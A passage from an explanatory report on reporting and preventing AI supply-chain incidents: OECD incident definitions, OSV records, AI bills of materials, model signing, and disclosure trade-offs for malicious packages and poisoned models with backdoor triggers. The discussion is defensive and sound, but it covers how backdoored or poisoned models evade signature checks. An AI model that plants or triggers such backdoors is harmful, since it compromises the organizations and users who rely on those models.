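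The framework has headings for details such as the severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the type of model. An OSV record has no place for most of these, and they would help a government see, for example, whether malicious dependencies were mainly affecting hospitals or banks. According to OECD material, the mandatory criteria cover the essential details of an incident, including a description. But the framework doesn't offer guidance on preventing or correcting an incident, which is the advice an affected user needs most.

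Its definitions also don't fit these cases well. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, violated rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. `lqc_model` has no known victim, so it would be a hazard at most. Because the file contained no AI model whose use could cause harm, it would qualify only if "development" includes a developer downloading parts for a system. The LiteLLM theft fits the definition of an incident better, but Perset and colleagues don't specify whether a stolen API key already counts as harm to property.

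Each attack should have two linked records. Security teams would maintain a technical record, and an entry in the OECD's monitor would cite that record's identifier and add the social and economic details. The monitor's two entries on the March attack could then have been merged automatically, because both would have cited the same identifier.

### Bills of materials

Even a good report helps users only if they know what their AI systems contain. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and packages. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first made for ordinary software. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024.

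Douglas used a tool called Syft to turn a list of Python requirements into a CycloneDX file, then ran OSV-Scanner to compare the components in the file with OSV's records. The scanner identified LiteLLM as malicious under MAL-2026-2144. A company that kept a CycloneDX file for every application could check them all this way as soon as an advisory appeared.

This works only if the bill of materials describes what the build received. A requirements file that lists `litellm` without a version doesn't show whether a job got version 1.82.6 or 1.82.8, and a bill made the following week would show whichever version was installed by then. The company therefore has to make a bill during each build and keep the old ones.

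The US minimum elements for a software bill of materials, published in 2021, include each component's name, version and supplier. CISA's draft revision of August 2025 added a hash for each component and a note of whether the bill was made before, during or after the build. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a bill of materials from December 2027, but it need cover only the top-level dependencies. A bill that met only this minimum would omit LiteLLM wherever another package had brought it in, so a company that wants to use its bills in an emergency should include transitive dependencies too.

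For a model, the bill should give the commit and a hash for every file, including the template and any scripts. Both formats can also record a model's ancestors. If Dev had listed the merged model's three parents in the earlier example, a search for `northlake/base` would have found the merged model even though its name and hash were new. But Dev doesn't have to list them, and a bill can be wrong or incomplete without anyone noticing.

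A bill of materials made during the build can't list what an agent installs later, so agents that load skills or packages while they work also need a running log with the same details.

### What a signature shows

A signature can show a user whether someone has altered a model since its publisher signed it. The process has three steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
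2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, which should be kept away from the account that uploads the model.
3. The user's software calculates the hashes again and uses the publisher's public key to check the list.

Suppose a thief used a stolen Hugging Face token to replace the weights of `northlake/base` for two days. The thief wouldn't have the private key, so the signature check would fail on any copy downloaded during that time. Users would know they were affected even if nobody had published the dates. The signature has to cover the whole folder, or the thief could change the template and leave the weights alone.

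The check would pass if the maker of `northlake/base` had planted the backdoor or had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. A criminal can also sign an impostor copy of a popular model with their own key. That signature would be valid, and a user would notice the problem only by checking whose signature it was.

A release with a valid signature can contain malware even when the publisher is honest, as LiteLLM found in October. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so comparing the release with it could have revealed the malware, though that takes more work than checking a signature.

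The build records contained a better clue, the name of the look-alike repository `Berri-AI/litellm`. A program that accepted only the real repository's exact name would have rejected the release. Users should therefore check which repository a component was built from as well as who signed it. These checks aren't enough for poisoned weights, because an accurate record of the training process doesn't show that the data was harmless.

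A report should also list any signing keys that users must stop trusting. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, two days after the attack. The change would not fully protect a company whose tools still accepted the old key.

### Cost, imitators, victims and false accusations

Fifteen fields are a lot to ask a volunteer to fill in, and most malicious packages don't need them all. People create 700 to 800 new projects a day on PyPI, and a report on a typosquat that was online for an hour needs only the package's name, a statement that every version is malicious and a few words of advice. The full list is for compromised releases of popular projects and for components that people are likely to have run.

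No one person has to complete the report. The finder knows how the package behaves, the registry has records of the exposure window and downloads, and the maintainer can investigate how the attackers got in. The first notice should identify the package and state the trigger, the known part of the exposure window and the required action. Contributors can add the rest later, provided the report shows what changed.

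Attackers can learn from a detailed report which trick got past the scanners. Ali's advisory includes the full command from the payload. Publishing it probably did little harm because the command was a standard one, but users didn't need it to check whether they were affected. For that, they needed the file's name, size and hash, and the server's address. The reporter could first send the details of how the file avoided detection to the hub and the makers of scanners, then publish them once the scanners could open such files.

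LiteLLM plans to give organizations fixes for its worst vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them, because it believes attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from its public fix. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers may not know about yet, although users outside the private registry have to wait. It would be the wrong approach to a malicious release, because the attackers already know about it and each hour without a public warning lets more people install it.

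Publishing a poisoned model's trigger lets users test their own copies, but it also lets anyone activate the backdoor in systems that still run the model. The finder could first give the trigger to the hub and known users, then publish it once most of those users have had time to replace the model.

A public record doesn't need victims' names. The company domains that Hudson Rock linked to the March theft would have been more useful in private warnings to each company than in a list for journalists. NHS England published its alert on LiteLLM but told affected health organizations to report to its security centre by telephone or email, so the public could read the advice without learning which organizations were affected.

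Confidential reports can still improve the public record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists reporter anonymity as one of seven design choices for a reporting system and also considers reports of near misses. A company that downloaded `lqc_model` but never loaded it had a near miss. It would have little reason to announce this under its own name, but a trusted body could collect such reports and publish the total, which would help establish how many of the 108 downloads led to a load. Completely anonymous reports would be harder to check, so the trusted body should know who sent each report.

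Reports can accuse people falsely, because scanners raise many false alarms and some malicious files are researchers' tests. This is partly why the fields for behaviour and actor are separate. Evidence that loading a file opens a connection to an unknown server is enough to justify a warning, whoever uploaded it, but calling the uploader a criminal requires different evidence. A report should name the account, which users can check against their own records, and leave out any guess about the person behind it. If a release was compromised, the report should also make clear that the maintainer was a victim.

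The finder should ask the uploader for an explanation if possible, but shouldn't delay a warning about a file that is already stealing passwords. The hub can block downloads in the meantime and restore the model if the explanation is convincing. If the report is wrong, the correction has to go in the record itself, because a note on the finder's website won't reach tools that have copied the report. OSV's `withdrawn` field lets those tools remove the accusation automatically.
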